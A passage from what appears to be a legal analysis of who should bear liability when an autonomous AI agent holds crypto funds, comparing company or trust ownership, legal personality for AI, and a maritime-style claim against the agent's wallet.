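A company or trust could own the agent's money, as Ayrey considered for Truth Terminal. Creditors would then have a defendant they could find, and the funders in the example would know the limit of their risk. Chaffer and colleagues suggest a special limited-liability entity for AI.

Limited liability can shift losses to creditors. If a company owned the token seller and had only the $50,000 in the wallet, its creditors would go unpaid for at least $150,000 unless they could also sue the developer personally. Developers could put each risky agent in its own company with few assets, so a rule of this kind needs compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit. A trust also needs a trustee who can pay, and a trustee who can't use a sealed key has no more control than the developer. The trust would need a contract account that the trustee can control in at least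 some circumstances, and the agent would then no longer have exclusive custody.

Legal personality goes further and makes the agent itself the owner and the defendant. It would settle who owns the wallet, and an honest agent could sign contracts in its own name. But a program cannot be punished with prison, and a fine can take only what the wallet holds. Developers could also try to avoid liability by saying that victims should sue the agent instead. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

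Maritime law offers a narrower model. A creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself, sometimes without finding its owner, and the court can seize and sell the ship to pay the debt without deciding that the ship is a person. A similar claim against an agent's wallet would give the token buyers a defendant immediately. The court could seize the $30,000 in USDC if Circle cooperated. For the $20,000 in ether, it could seize only a server, and switching that off permanently might destroy the only copy of the key.
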